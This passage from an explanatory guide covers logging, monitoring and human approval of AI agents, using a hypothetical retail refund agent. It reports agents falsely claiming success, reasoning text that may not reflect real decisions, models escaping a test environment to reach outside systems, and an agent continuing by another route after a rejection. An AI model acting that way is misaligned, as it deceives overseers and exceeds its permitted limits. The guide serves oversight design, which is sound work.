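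In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as that purpose lasts. These rules apply to logs, and national data protection authorities enforce them. Possible future use is a poor reason to store 183,000 customers' messages. But the GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, and a retailer that deleted the evidence behind a refusal would struggle to show that it had treated the customer properly.

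Neither extreme suits the refund agent. Wang recommends writing a policy before switching on the capture of text, covering what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it. The retailer's policy, which assumes that customers have 60 days to object to a decision, looks like this:

| Record | What the retailer keeps | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
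| Tool calls and approvals | Order number and amount as raw values; other parameters by type | 183 days | Product team, reviewers, investigators |
| Text to and from the model | All of it, in a separate store without repetition | 60 days | Reviewers and investigators, for a named case |
| Text from disputed cases | All of it | Until the dispute ends | The people handling the dispute |
| Passwords, keys and full card numbers | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody |

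The 60 days of text take up about 6 GB. Under this compromise, if an attack is discovered after three months, the list of payments will remain but the messages will be gone, unless a customer disputed the case. A retailer that feared slow fraud more than a leak could reasonably choose a longer period. Canada's guide also reminds departments of litigation holds, which suspend deletion when records may be needed in court.

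### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as chain-of-thought, before they give an answer. This text looks like the ideal record of why an agent acted. The Australian addendum suggests documenting it as one optional way to explain an agent's decisions, for example by using models built to reason this way or by prompting the model to "think step-by-step".

For the refund agent, such text might be "The photograph shows ordinary wear, and the policy excludes wear." If entry 4 is "crack found in jug", a reviewer can see that the agent either ignored or misread the sub-agent's answer. The tool records alone would show a finding of damage followed by a refusal, but not how the agent got from one to the other.

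But written reasoning is another output of the model, and it may not describe the computation that produced the decision. A model can refuse a refund because of one detail and write about another. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what frontier models do. Standard formats do not help with this because, as Wang notes, a trace describes the steps that the software recorded and does not expose the model's private reasoning.

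The retailer should therefore store the text as the model's explanation, in a field separate from the facts. A suspicious passage is worth following up because it may point to a misread date or a hidden instruction. An innocent or missing passage proves little. If the provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, the retailer should note this in the record so that an investigator doesn't mistake the summary for the original.

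A short decision record, with facts supplied by the harness, is a better basis for explaining a decision. For a refusal, it would list the policy version, the rule applied, the delivery date and the record it came from, and the sub-agent's finding. The model has to name the rule, but the harness can copy the rest from the tool results, and a reviewer can check each item against its source. Australia's addendum recommends auditable decision records of this kind where the reasoning text could reveal personal or sensitive information, but they are just as useful where the text could be wrong.

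### Keeping the agent away from its own records

In the Five Eyes scenario of the patching agent, a malicious insider gets the agent to delete the firewall logs while it installs updates. Those logs record what passed through the company's network, so deleting them could hide an earlier intrusion. Finding out who requested the deletion depends on where the agent's own log is stored. If the agent can write to that storage as freely as to the rest of the file system, a second request could remove the evidence of the first.

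Canada's guide calls for recording all of an agent's actions in a system that the agent cannot change. ASD's ACSC recommends isolating agents in enclaves (closed-off parts of the network) with no write access to logs. In the retailer's case, the harness writes the log entries. It sends each one to a separate logging service, which records when it arrived and stores it. The harness's credential lets it add entries but not change or delete them, and the agent has no tool that can reach the service.

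People can alter logs too, so the retailer puts its cybersecurity team in charge of log storage instead of the product team whose work the logs record.

The retention periods require some deletion. ASD's ACSC advises holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. In the patching scenario, the clean-up request would have waited in a queue, where a reviewer could have seen that it came from outside the privileged IT group and arrived with an unrelated task. The retailer applies the same review to every deletion except the scheduled ones at 60 and 183 days. A person sets that schedule, and no agent can change it.

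### How a hash chain reveals an alteration

Access controls fail if an attacker obtains an administrator's password. A hash chain can make the attacker's changes to log entries detectable, though it does not prevent them. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 256-bit fingerprints.

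In a chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ),

where H is the hash function and hₙ the fingerprint of entry n. Changing one entry therefore changes every later fingerprint as well.

A toy function makes this easy to check by hand. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the refund amount, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first calculation uses 1 as the previous fingerprint. Refunds of $48, $240 and $35 give the fingerprints in the third column. Someone then changes the second refund to $190, so that it seems to have needed no approval.

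| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Altered amount | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48 | 31 × 1 + 48 = 79, remainder 79 | $48 | 79 |
| 2 | $240 | 31 × 79 + 240 = 2,689, remainder 695 | $190 | 31 × 79 + 190 = 2,639, remainder 645 |
| 3 | $35 | 31 × 695 + 35 = 21,580, remainder 643 | $35 | 31 × 645 + 35 = 20,030, remainder 90 |

A checker who recalculates the chain gets 645 for the second entry, but the logged fingerprint is 695. If the attacker also replaces 695 with 645, the third entry no longer matches, because recalculating it from 645 gives 90 and the log has 643. The attacker can change 643 to 90 as well, which makes the whole chain consistent, but anyone who kept a copy of the original last fingerprint, 643, will see the difference.

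So the retailer has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside the log administrators' control, such as its auditor. If it does this every hour, an attacker can rewrite only the entries added since the last copy without being detected. A forger could easily find another amount that gives the same remainder with the toy function, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256.

Commercial products already combine this technique with agent traces. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) describe the platform they developed, also called Traccia. It turns OpenTelemetry records into a hashed ledger and produces evidence packages matched to articles of the EU AI Act, including those on record-keeping and human oversight. A matching fingerprint is good evidence that nobody changed a record, but not that the recorded oversight was effective.

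Chains and privacy rules can conflict, because deleting a customer's message from the middle of a chain looks like tampering. The retailer can avoid this by keeping the message elsewhere and putting only its fingerprint in the chain. It can then delete the message after 60 days and leave the chain intact. If a value is short, such as a phone number, an attacker could run every possible value through the fingerprint function until one matched. The harness should therefore add a long random number to the value before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number together with the message.

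### What a hash chain cannot show

A hash chain can reveal changes made to an entry after it joins the chain, but not whether the entry was true in the first place. In the Five Eyes procurement scenario, the attacker approves payments under the agent's trusted identity, and a check of the chain would confirm that nobody had altered the records of those approvals. The sub-agent's mistaken "crack found" would pass the same check. A failed check shows roughly where the alteration is, but not who made it or what the entry said before, so the retailer also needs a backup copy.

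The chain also contains nothing about actions that nobody recorded. If a software update breaks the payment tool's recording code, the remaining entries will still link together without a gap. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes the same problem on monitoring screens, where an empty display can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A service can stay available, with few errors, while one transfer silently drops events.

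The retailer can catch some of these gaps by counting. The refund agent normally produces about 10,000 tool-call records a day. If that drops to 9,000 while refund requests hold steady, one of the ten calls is probably no longer reaching the log. The harness could also number each task's entries, so that a missing number would reveal an entry lost on its way to the logging service. Neither method finds a payment made outside the harness, such as one made with a stolen key. That payment appears only in the payment system's records.

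## Monitoring agents and verifying their actions

To find payments made with a stolen key, the retailer has to compare the agent's log with the payment system's records, and it has to do this soon enough to limit the loss. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) distinguishes tools that collect records for later analysis from systems that intervene while the agent is running.

While an agent is running, the organisation uses records for monitoring, which means watching for signs of trouble, and for verification, which means checking whether a particular action happened. The retailer needs both because the trace of a refund can look normal even when the money never reached the customer.

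### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold raises an alert when a number in the records crosses a limit. IMDA's example is too many repeated tool calls within a set time, and the Australian Government addendum suggests alerts for high token use and slow responses. The retailer might set an alert for three rejected payment calls in one case, or for more than 60 refunds in an hour, since the agent normally handles about 42 requests an hour.

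Such rules cost little, and staff can see at once why an alert went off. But an attacker who obtained 10 false refunds an hour would stay below the limit of 60. Limits also go out of date. After a Christmas sale, honest requests might exceed 60 an hour all day, and staff would soon ignore the alert.

A broken rule raises no alerts, so, like a log that has stopped recording, it can make it look as if nothing has gone wrong. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant system in which 67 checks ran on empty text for months without anyone noticing. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check works. The retailer can test its rule the same way, by sending a test case that makes three forbidden payment calls.

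### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection compares a run with a statistical model of normal runs. It might use the number of steps, the order of tool calls, the time taken and the amount paid. If the refund agent made 25 tool calls instead of the usual ten, or emailed the customer before paying, the detector could flag the run even though nobody had written a rule about it.

However, unusual cases are often sound. For example, an agent needs more tool calls to help a customer who returns six items at once. An agent can also make the same mistake routinely. If it has misread the refund policy since its launch, the detector will treat the misreading as normal.

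Skipped steps are hard to detect too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, because the remaining steps look normal. If the refund agent forgets to check for an earlier refund, the trace still contains nine normal tool calls. The paper's detector compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs. If the check is always required, the retailer can more simply set the payment tool to block any payment without a recorded check.

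An alert sent after the payment can't prevent the loss. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes checking a run step by step and halting it before the next step if something looks wrong. For the refund agent, this check would have to finish before the eighth tool call, which moves the money. The paper found that general-purpose models struggled to recognise anomalous runs, while a model trained to detect them did better.

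### Agents that watch other agents

A second model can read the trace, the customer's message and the refund policy, and flag anything inconsistent, including problems that are hard to define in advance, such as a photograph that shows a different kettle from the one ordered. In one of IMDA's case studies, the company Cyber Sierra has an agent that fills in security questionnaires, and uses a model to check whether each answer addresses the question and matches the evidence. Similarity scores provide another check, and the run ends if the answer has not passed both checks within three attempts.

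Having a model read every trace can be expensive. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agents from records of real use, reduces the cost by having ordinary software search all the traces for a pattern and a small model read only the matches. The retailer could monitor its agent this way, but the model would not read any faulty traces that the search missed.

An agent's false report can also mislead the model monitoring it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. Agents failed in 895 of the 4,029 retail runs. In nearly half of these failures, or about one in ten retail runs, the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by announcing a refund that was not in the database.

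Advani asked five models to tell these false successes from real ones. The best model gave a random false success a more suspicious score than a random real one 64% of the time, where guessing would yield 50%. Even giving the models the full description of the correct outcome did not help, because they treated confident wording as evidence of completion. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs reached about 83% on the same measure, on tasks that were not in its training data.

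The classifier does not transfer well between airline and retail tasks. Its score fell to about 0.69, although 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind recovered most of the loss. Advani also reports that it found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judging model when both flagged the same share of runs. This probably overstates the gap, because nearly half of the judging models' test cases were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the cases could find only about a fifth of the false successes. The judging models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

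### How well monitors find ordinary faults

*TRAIL* (2025) was an early test of whether models can find errors in agents' traces. It contains 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). The leading models of early 2025 performed modestly at best. *AgentCompass* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool, reports a location accuracy of 0.250 on TRAIL's coding traces, the highest in its comparison. Only a quarter of the steps the tool flagged matched a marked error. Some of the other flagged steps may have been real errors, since the tool's developers found mistakes that the human annotators had missed.

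Newer results are not much better. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ten kinds of fault into five agent applications and gave models 275 traces, 25 of them without a fault. The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the correct fault type in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with 9% for guessing. In runs where the fault was in a specific component, it identified that component 31% of the time.

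The results depended heavily on the type of fault. When a tool returned an explicit error, DeepSeek's top three answers included the correct one in 24 of 25 cases. When a safety check wrongly let a request through, they included it in only 1 of 25, because the trace contained an ordinary "pass". Adding a normal run of the same task for comparison helped some models recognise slow tools and oversized responses, but not a bypassed safety check. A monitoring model is therefore least useful for catching wrong decisions that look correct, which are the ones the retailer most needs it to catch.

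Naming a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these figures may understate how useful a monitor is as an alarm. But DeepSeek also reported faults in 3 of the 25 fault-free runs. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 120 of the retailer's requests a day, although 25 runs are too few for a firm estimate. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, nearly half of DeepSeek's first choices changed.

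They also found that a short version of each trace, with one line per step, worked about as well as the full text. Checking all 275 traces cost $1.91 with the short versions and $16.45 with the full text. At those prices, checking 1,000 traces a day would cost about $7 a day with the short versions or $60 with the full text.

### How many alerts are real

Suppose that 5 of the retailer's 1,000 daily requests end in a faulty decision. A detector catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of sound cases. It finds 4 of the 5 faults, but also flags about 20 of the 995 sound cases. Staff receive about 24 alerts a day, and only 4 are real. Most alerts are false because sound cases outnumber faulty ones 199 to 1.

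Most detectors give each case a score, and the deployer chooses the score that triggers an alert. The table shows possible results for two other settings over ten days, with 50 faulty and 9,950 sound cases. The rates are invented, and each alert takes ten minutes to review.

| Alert setting | Faults caught | Sound cases flagged | Total alerts | Faults missed | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
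| Only very suspicious cases | 25 (50%) | 50 (0.5%) | 75 | 25 | 1¼ hours |
| Original setting | 40 (80%) | 199 (2%) | 239 | 10 | 4 hours |
| Slightly suspicious cases too | 47 (94%) | 796 (8%) | 843 | 3 | 14 hours |

The most sensitive setting finds seven more faults than the original one but produces 604 more alerts. Staff would spend about 14 hours reviewing alerts for each additional fault. That time isn't justified for a $50 overpayment, but it might be if the fault exposed other customers' data.

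Advani's classifier had the same trade-off. When it flagged 5% of runs, it found 51% of the false successes, and 72% of its alerts were correct. When it flagged 20%, it found 89% of the false successes, but only 31% of its alerts were correct.

A deployer whose faults are rarer than those in a test should expect a smaller share of its alerts to be correct. About 7% of the runs in that test were false successes, and at the setting that flagged 10% of runs, half of the classifier's alerts were right. Only 0.5% of the retailer's cases are faulty, so with the same error rates it would get about 57 alerts a day, fewer than 4 of them real. The retailer should therefore ask a vendor how common faults were in the vendor's tests.

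The retailer must also measure how many faults its detector misses, since missed faults raise no alerts. Reviewing unflagged cases at random is slow, because only about one in 976 is faulty. It is quicker to send 50 deliberately faulty cases through a test copy of the system and count the alerts. The count shows how well the detector finds the faults that the testers thought of.

### Matching the response to the alert

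IMDA recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each type of alert. Staff can review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time. A more serious alert may require halting the agent until a person has assessed it, and a catastrophic malfunction or compromise may require shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback. The retailer adds a milder response, holding a single case:

| Alert | Response |
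|---|---|
| The photograph check was slow but worked on the second attempt | The product team reviews it on Monday |
| The anomaly detector flags a refund before payment | The harness holds that case for a reviewer, and the agent continues with others |
| The agent repeatedly tries to open other customers' records | The harness halts the agent until a reviewer has assessed the attempts |
| Several payments have no matching agent record | The cybersecurity team shuts the agent down and revokes its key, and staff take over the requests |

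Holding only the flagged case matters because most alerts are false. If each of the 24 daily alerts halted the whole agent for ten minutes, the agent would be idle for four hours a day, mostly because of false alerts.

ASD's ACSC also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, a rule could lower an agent's refund limit from $200 to $20 after an unusual rise in refunds, until someone investigates. Small refunds would continue, and a false alarm would only delay larger ones.

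### Why an agent's report is not evidence

The refund agent's report that it has paid $48 is text from a language model, and the payment system may have no record of the payment. Models that write out their reasoning are not necessarily more reliable. In Advani's comparison, a reasoning model had the highest share of false successes among its failures, at 79%. In its written reasoning, the model tended to explain why an action should have worked without checking that it had.

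Telling the agent to check its own work may not help much. In *TraceDance*, models passed 67.9% of tests on average when the next tool call only had to be well formed, but 8.1% when they had to make a check before proceeding.

A tool's success message is better evidence than the agent's own report, but it can also be wrong. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) lists tools that fail silently or return unexpected results among the problems an agent may not notice. For example, a payment tool might return "accepted" for a refund that the bank rejects an hour later.

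ASD's ACSC recommends using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. Some of Advani's data suggest that independent checks help. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the system's state, false successes made up only 3% of failures. Advani treats the benefit of independent checks as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only setting that allowed them and it differed from the others in several ways.

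### A daily reconciliation

Reconciliation means comparing records from separate systems to find entries that disagree. Each night, the retailer's software matches the agent's reports with the payment system, the order database and the emails in the customer record. It matches them by case and order number. These are one night's invented mismatches:

| Case | Agent's report | Payment system | Order database | Email to customer | Likely problem |
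|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $48 paid | No payment | Not refunded | $48 refunded | False report of success |
| B | No report | $57 paid | $57 refunded | None | Stolen key or lost log entry |
| C | $65 paid | $56 paid | $56 refunded | $65 refunded | Wrong amount |
| D | $35 paid | $35 paid | Not refunded | $35 refunded | Failed database update |
| E | Refused | No payment | Not refunded | $80 refunded | Wrong email |

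In these five cases, the agent's reports and the payment system both total $148, so comparing daily totals would have shown no discrepancy, even though one customer is owed $48, another is owed $9 and someone may have stolen $57.

The reconciliation software needs its own read-only access to each system. If it checked records through the agent's payment tool, a fault in that tool could give the agent and the software the same wrong result. The software also has to allow for delays, because a refund issued just before midnight may not reach the payment records until the next day.

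Nightly checks are too slow for case B, because a thief with the agent's key could steal up to the daily cap of $60,000 before the next comparison. The retailer therefore checks every ten minutes for payments without a matching report, and runs the other comparisons nightly.

Reconciliation cannot detect that a refund was paid on a false claim or wrongly refused, because in both cases all four records match on what the agent did. Finding these errors still depends on the detectors, complaints and people who review cases.

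### Checking messages before they go out

Case E would not have happened if software had compared the email with the decision before the agent sent it. Checking an agent's output before anyone relies on it is called output validation. ASD's ACSC recommends confirming critical details against multiple sources and having redundant agents check each other's outputs. If the agents use the same model, though, they may make the same mistake.

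Fixed rules can check numbers more reliably. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses the rule that every figure an agent states must trace back to a tool result. The retailer's harness could apply this to amounts, order numbers and delivery dates, and block any email with an untraceable figure.

A figure can trace back to a tool result and still be wrong. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its agent in July. A customer had received a mistyped email offering 24 rolls for $69.50 instead of 48, and the agent confirmed the wrong quantity. If an agent's tool had retrieved that email, the error would have traced back to a tool result. The check should therefore name the authoritative source for each kind of figure, such as the price database for prices.

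### Tools outside the monitored boundary

The retailer can record the photograph it sends to the supplier's sub-agent and the answer it gets back, but not what happens in between. The sub-agent might pass the photograph to another company or keep a copy. ASD's ACSC warns that a compromised agent could use tools to extract data unnoticed and a malfunctioning tool could leak it.

Other systems record some of this activity. The retailer's network records show which outside addresses its own systems contact, and the order database records every program that reads it. An unfamiliar address or an unexplained read is grounds for an alert, even if the agent's trace looks normal. For activity on the supplier's systems, the retailer depends on the logs the contract entitles it to see.

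Monitoring only an agent's approved tools is not enough, because agents can also reach other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models left their intended testing environment, partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in third-party software. They reached the internet and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. A refund agent is unlikely to do the same, because the test measured hacking ability and OpenAI had deliberately left the usual safeguards off.

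### Slow drift from the approved purpose

An agent's behaviour can drift from its approved purpose without any single decision looking wrong. A new model version, notes in the agent's memory or small changes to its instructions could all cause this. ASD's ACSC advises comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. This would reveal that someone had changed the refund agent's goal from "apply the policy" to "keep customers happy", but not that the agent had become more generous under the same instructions.

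To notice that, the retailer has to measure behaviour over time. CUSUM, a classical statistical method that *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* applies to running agents, adds up small deviations until they become large enough for an alarm. Suppose the agent normally accepts damage as the reason for 30% of its refunds. The retailer ignores the first percentage point above this and calculates each day:

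new sum = previous sum + today's percentage − 31, or zero if the result is negative.

The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 5. If the daily figures are 31, 32, 32, 33 and 33%, the sums are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6, so the alarm goes off on the fifth day. A fixed alert at 35% would not go off.

The cause could also be a badly packed batch of kettles. To check whether the agent has changed, the retailer can give a test copy of it the same 100 old cases every week. If the copy starts accepting claims it used to refuse, the agent has changed rather than the customers. IMDA recommends continued testing after deployment for this reason, and lists degraded performance and model updates among the events that should trigger a formal review.

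### A central control tower

The retailer has to monitor these alerts and comparisons for each of its 14 registered agents. It could do so with the control tower that the Australian Government addendum recommends, which collects data on all the agents in real time. Business, system and governance staff can use it to see which agents are running, what they cost, and whether they comply with the rules. The tower may also trace errors and recommend or automate responses to incidents.

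A central view can reveal problems that no single team would recognise. If a shared address service slows down, six teams might each notice a minor delay in their own agent, while staff in the control tower would see that all six delays have the same cause. Night cover is also cheaper, because one person can watch all 14 agents for urgent alerts instead of each of the 14 teams staffing its own night shift.

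Local teams may stop watching because they assume the control tower will notice any problem. Central staff can see that an agent is running and within budget, but may not know that a refund for "ordinary wear" breaks the policy. Wu's records illustrate the danger, with 22 failures over eight weeks that raised no useful alarm and lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. People found about 70% of them by looking at the output, although the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks.

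In one case, a model received an error page in its input text and turned it into a report about an invented crisis at Hugging Face. The automated checks found nothing wrong. Wu studied a single system and included only failures that at first went unnoticed, so the 70% does not apply to failures in general. It is still good evidence that dashboards cannot replace people who know what the output should look like.

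The guidance differs on how much monitoring should overlap. The Australian Government addendum suggests allocating responsibilities so that monitoring duties don't overlap, while ASD's ACSC wants several independent systems that check one another. Overlap is useful when two teams look at the same agent in different ways, but harmful if each expects the other to respond to an alert.

The retailer therefore makes one team responsible for each type of alert but lets teams overlap in what they observe. The control tower watches for outages, unusual costs and unmatched payments at all hours. The product team reads 20 randomly chosen cases a day, including the emails to customers, even if there has been no alert.

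## Human approval of agent actions

Monitoring usually detects a wrong payment only after the money has gone. A human checkpoint can prevent the payment, but it takes staff time, delays customers, and doesn't help if the approver misses the mistake. The retailer therefore has to decide which actions are worth a checkpoint and find out whether its approvers notice errors.

### Choosing the actions that wait for a person

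Whether an action should wait for approval depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how likely a mistake is and how easily staff could undo it. These factors can conflict. Staff can't unsend an email telling a customer about a decision, for example, but a clumsy sentence in it does little harm.

The Government of Canada makes confirmation the default. Departments should include a review step whenever an agent changes a system, for instance by sending, spending or updating a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. IMDA instead lists cases that may need approval: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set for themselves. ASD's ACSC concentrates on actions with a high impact or a high cost of error, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. For the refund agent, the three texts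 lead to different answers:

| Action | Government of Canada | IMDA | ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | No approval | No approval | No approval |
| Close a case that staff can reopen with one click | No approval | No approval | No approval |
| Email a decision to a customer | Approval | Approval, if the retailer treats every email as irreversible | No approval, if the retailer rates the impact as low |
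| Pay $48 | Approval | No approval, if the retailer sets a higher limit | No approval, if the retailer rates the impact as low |
| Pay $240 | Approval | Approval, if this exceeds the retailer's limit | Approval, if the retailer rates the impact as high |

The $200 threshold fails the Canadian test, because a refund is hard to take back once the customer has the money. The guide is written for federal departments, so the retailer doesn't have to follow it. IMDA's text is less clear, because it gives payments as an example of an irreversible action but also describes agents that ask for approval only when a payment exceeds a set amount.

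IMDA's category of unusual behaviour covers cases that a check on the amount alone would miss. Its example is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. For the retailer, an unusual case might be a customer's third damage claim in a month.

ASD's ACSC says that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent that misreads a photograph may also misjudge whether it needs help, and a manipulative message could persuade it that approval is unnecessary. In the same guidance, ASD's ACSC says that agents should stop and ask when a situation is uncertain. The two rules are compatible if the agent can add approval checkpoints but cannot remove them.

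Dayos, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored its internal IT requests for severity and reversibility, and asked whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. An organisation should keep a task away from the agent entirely if a mistake would be serious and an approver would probably miss it.

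### What the $200 threshold costs and what it misses

An approver takes three minutes to read a refund request and one minute to write down a reason. Approving all 1,000 daily requests would take about 67 hours, or more than eight full shifts. Approving only the 50 above $200 would take 3 hours 20 minutes.

A rough calculation shows where the threshold should be. The expected saving from one check is

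amount × chance of error × chance that the approver catches it × share of the money that the retailer could not recover later.

Suppose staff time costs $30 an hour, so a check costs $2, and that 2% of refunds are wrong and approvers catch 70% of the errors. If the retailer can't recover any of the money it wrongly pays, a check pays for itself on refunds above $143. If it can recover half, a check pays for itself on refunds above $286. The $200 threshold lies between these amounts.

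The chance of error matters as much as the amount. If warning signs, such as repeated claims, raise the chance of error from 2% to 10%, and no money is recoverable, a check is worthwhile for claims above $29. Sending suspicious small claims to an approver would therefore be a better use of time than lowering the threshold for everyone.

Most errors never reach an approver. If the 2% error rate applies to refunds of every size, and those above $200 average $300, the one wrong large refund a day costs $300 and the 19 wrong small ones cost $950 in total. Even a perfect approver would catch only one error in 20, though that error would account for 24% of the money wrongly refunded.

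The threshold also misses errors spread over several small payments. If a customer falsely reports five $150 items as damaged, the agent can refund $750 without approval because each refund is below $200. The retailer can prevent this by applying the limit to a customer's total refunds over 30 days. The reviewers who handle customers' objections deal with wrongful refusals.

### What an approval request should contain

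IMDA recommends short, clear requests rather than long logs, with useful extra facts such as the risk of the action. For the $240 blender, the approver could see this:

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay $240 to the original card; hard to recover afterwards |
| Rule | Current refund policy, damage on arrival |
| Evidence | Customer's photograph beside the product picture; delivery date |
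| Related actions | Two other refunds to this customer in 30 days, $310 in total |
| Not established | Whether the jug cracked before or after delivery |
| Choices | Approve, change the amount, reject with a reason, or send for investigation |

The line on related actions matters because each step of a harmful sequence can look acceptable on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links earlier actions to their combined consequence, whereas an ordinary log would list the same facts in chronological order.

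Many approval requests describe an action but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent run all actions without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

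In another of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent adds an explanation in plain language. For a long database command, it tells the engineer that the command will make a compressed backup and leave the original unchanged. The explanation helps only if it is accurate. The retailer's harness should therefore copy the amount, the order and the recipient from the payment call, so that a mistaken summary by the model can't hide them.

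An approval request should show the agent's argument for a payment last, if at all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions. The developers withhold the agent's own messages from that model because they could lead it to a bad decision. A persuasive argument could mislead a human approver in the same way.

An approval should cover one payment, for an exact amount and a specific order. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, notes that some coding agents distinguish approval of a single action from permission for a whole session. Session permission interrupts people less often, but they end up authorising actions they haven't seen.

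Rejections need as much care as approvals. After one practitioner in that study refused several requests, the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the intended limit. Similarly, if an approver rejects the $240 refund, the refund agent could pay $190 on the same order without asking. After a rejection, the payment tool should therefore block all further payments on that order until a person lifts the block.

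If nobody answers the approval request, the payment should stay on hold. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when approvers are unreachable. If payments were released after 30 minutes without an answer, a staff shortage at night would lead to automatic approval.

### Editing a plan instead of answering yes or no

A yes-or-no decision is enough for a single payment with clear evidence. For more complex work, IMDA suggests letting a person edit the agent's plan before it starts. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a $900 order because two items are broken, one is missing and one is unwanted, and the agent proposes to refund everything. Simply rejecting the plan wouldn't tell the agent what to change. An approver who can edit the plan can have the agent refund the broken items, check the courier's record for the missing one and ask for the unwanted one back.

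Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to consider plans more closely than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. Closer attention probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since users may dislike a plan for many reasons and most single commands are harmless.

An agent can still go wrong while carrying out a good plan. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The agent often could not find the price for a child and estimated it, which nobody could have seen in the plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which helping to plan did not lead users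 to trust an agent appropriately. The retailer should treat an approved plan as a limit on what the agent may do, and keep the checkpoint on large payments.

### Do approvers catch errors?

Anthropic, which has a product to promote, ran the largest test. It had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check, the successor to the model described above, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

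The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic was also about to make the automated check its default. But even if real developers were three times as careful, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. Adding human approval to the automated check would have blocked only six more commands, 943 instead of 937.

People often miss subtle mistakes in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that these tests covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

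Participants who knew the work better fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no clear difference. This gives the retailer a reason to choose approvers who know refund policy over people who are good with AI tools.

Passing tests can also falsely reassure people outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. A refund approver could easily treat "all policy checks passed" the same way.

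A better display may not stop people from accepting wrong answers. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a screen that listed the requirements of a task and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People found errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small study. They were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 on the ordinary screen. Rows of green check marks may have reassured them, even where the agent had mistakenly marked a requirement as met.

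### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop reading them. In Anthropic's test, about 17% of testers refused the dangerous command early in a session, but only about 5% did so after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop could be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

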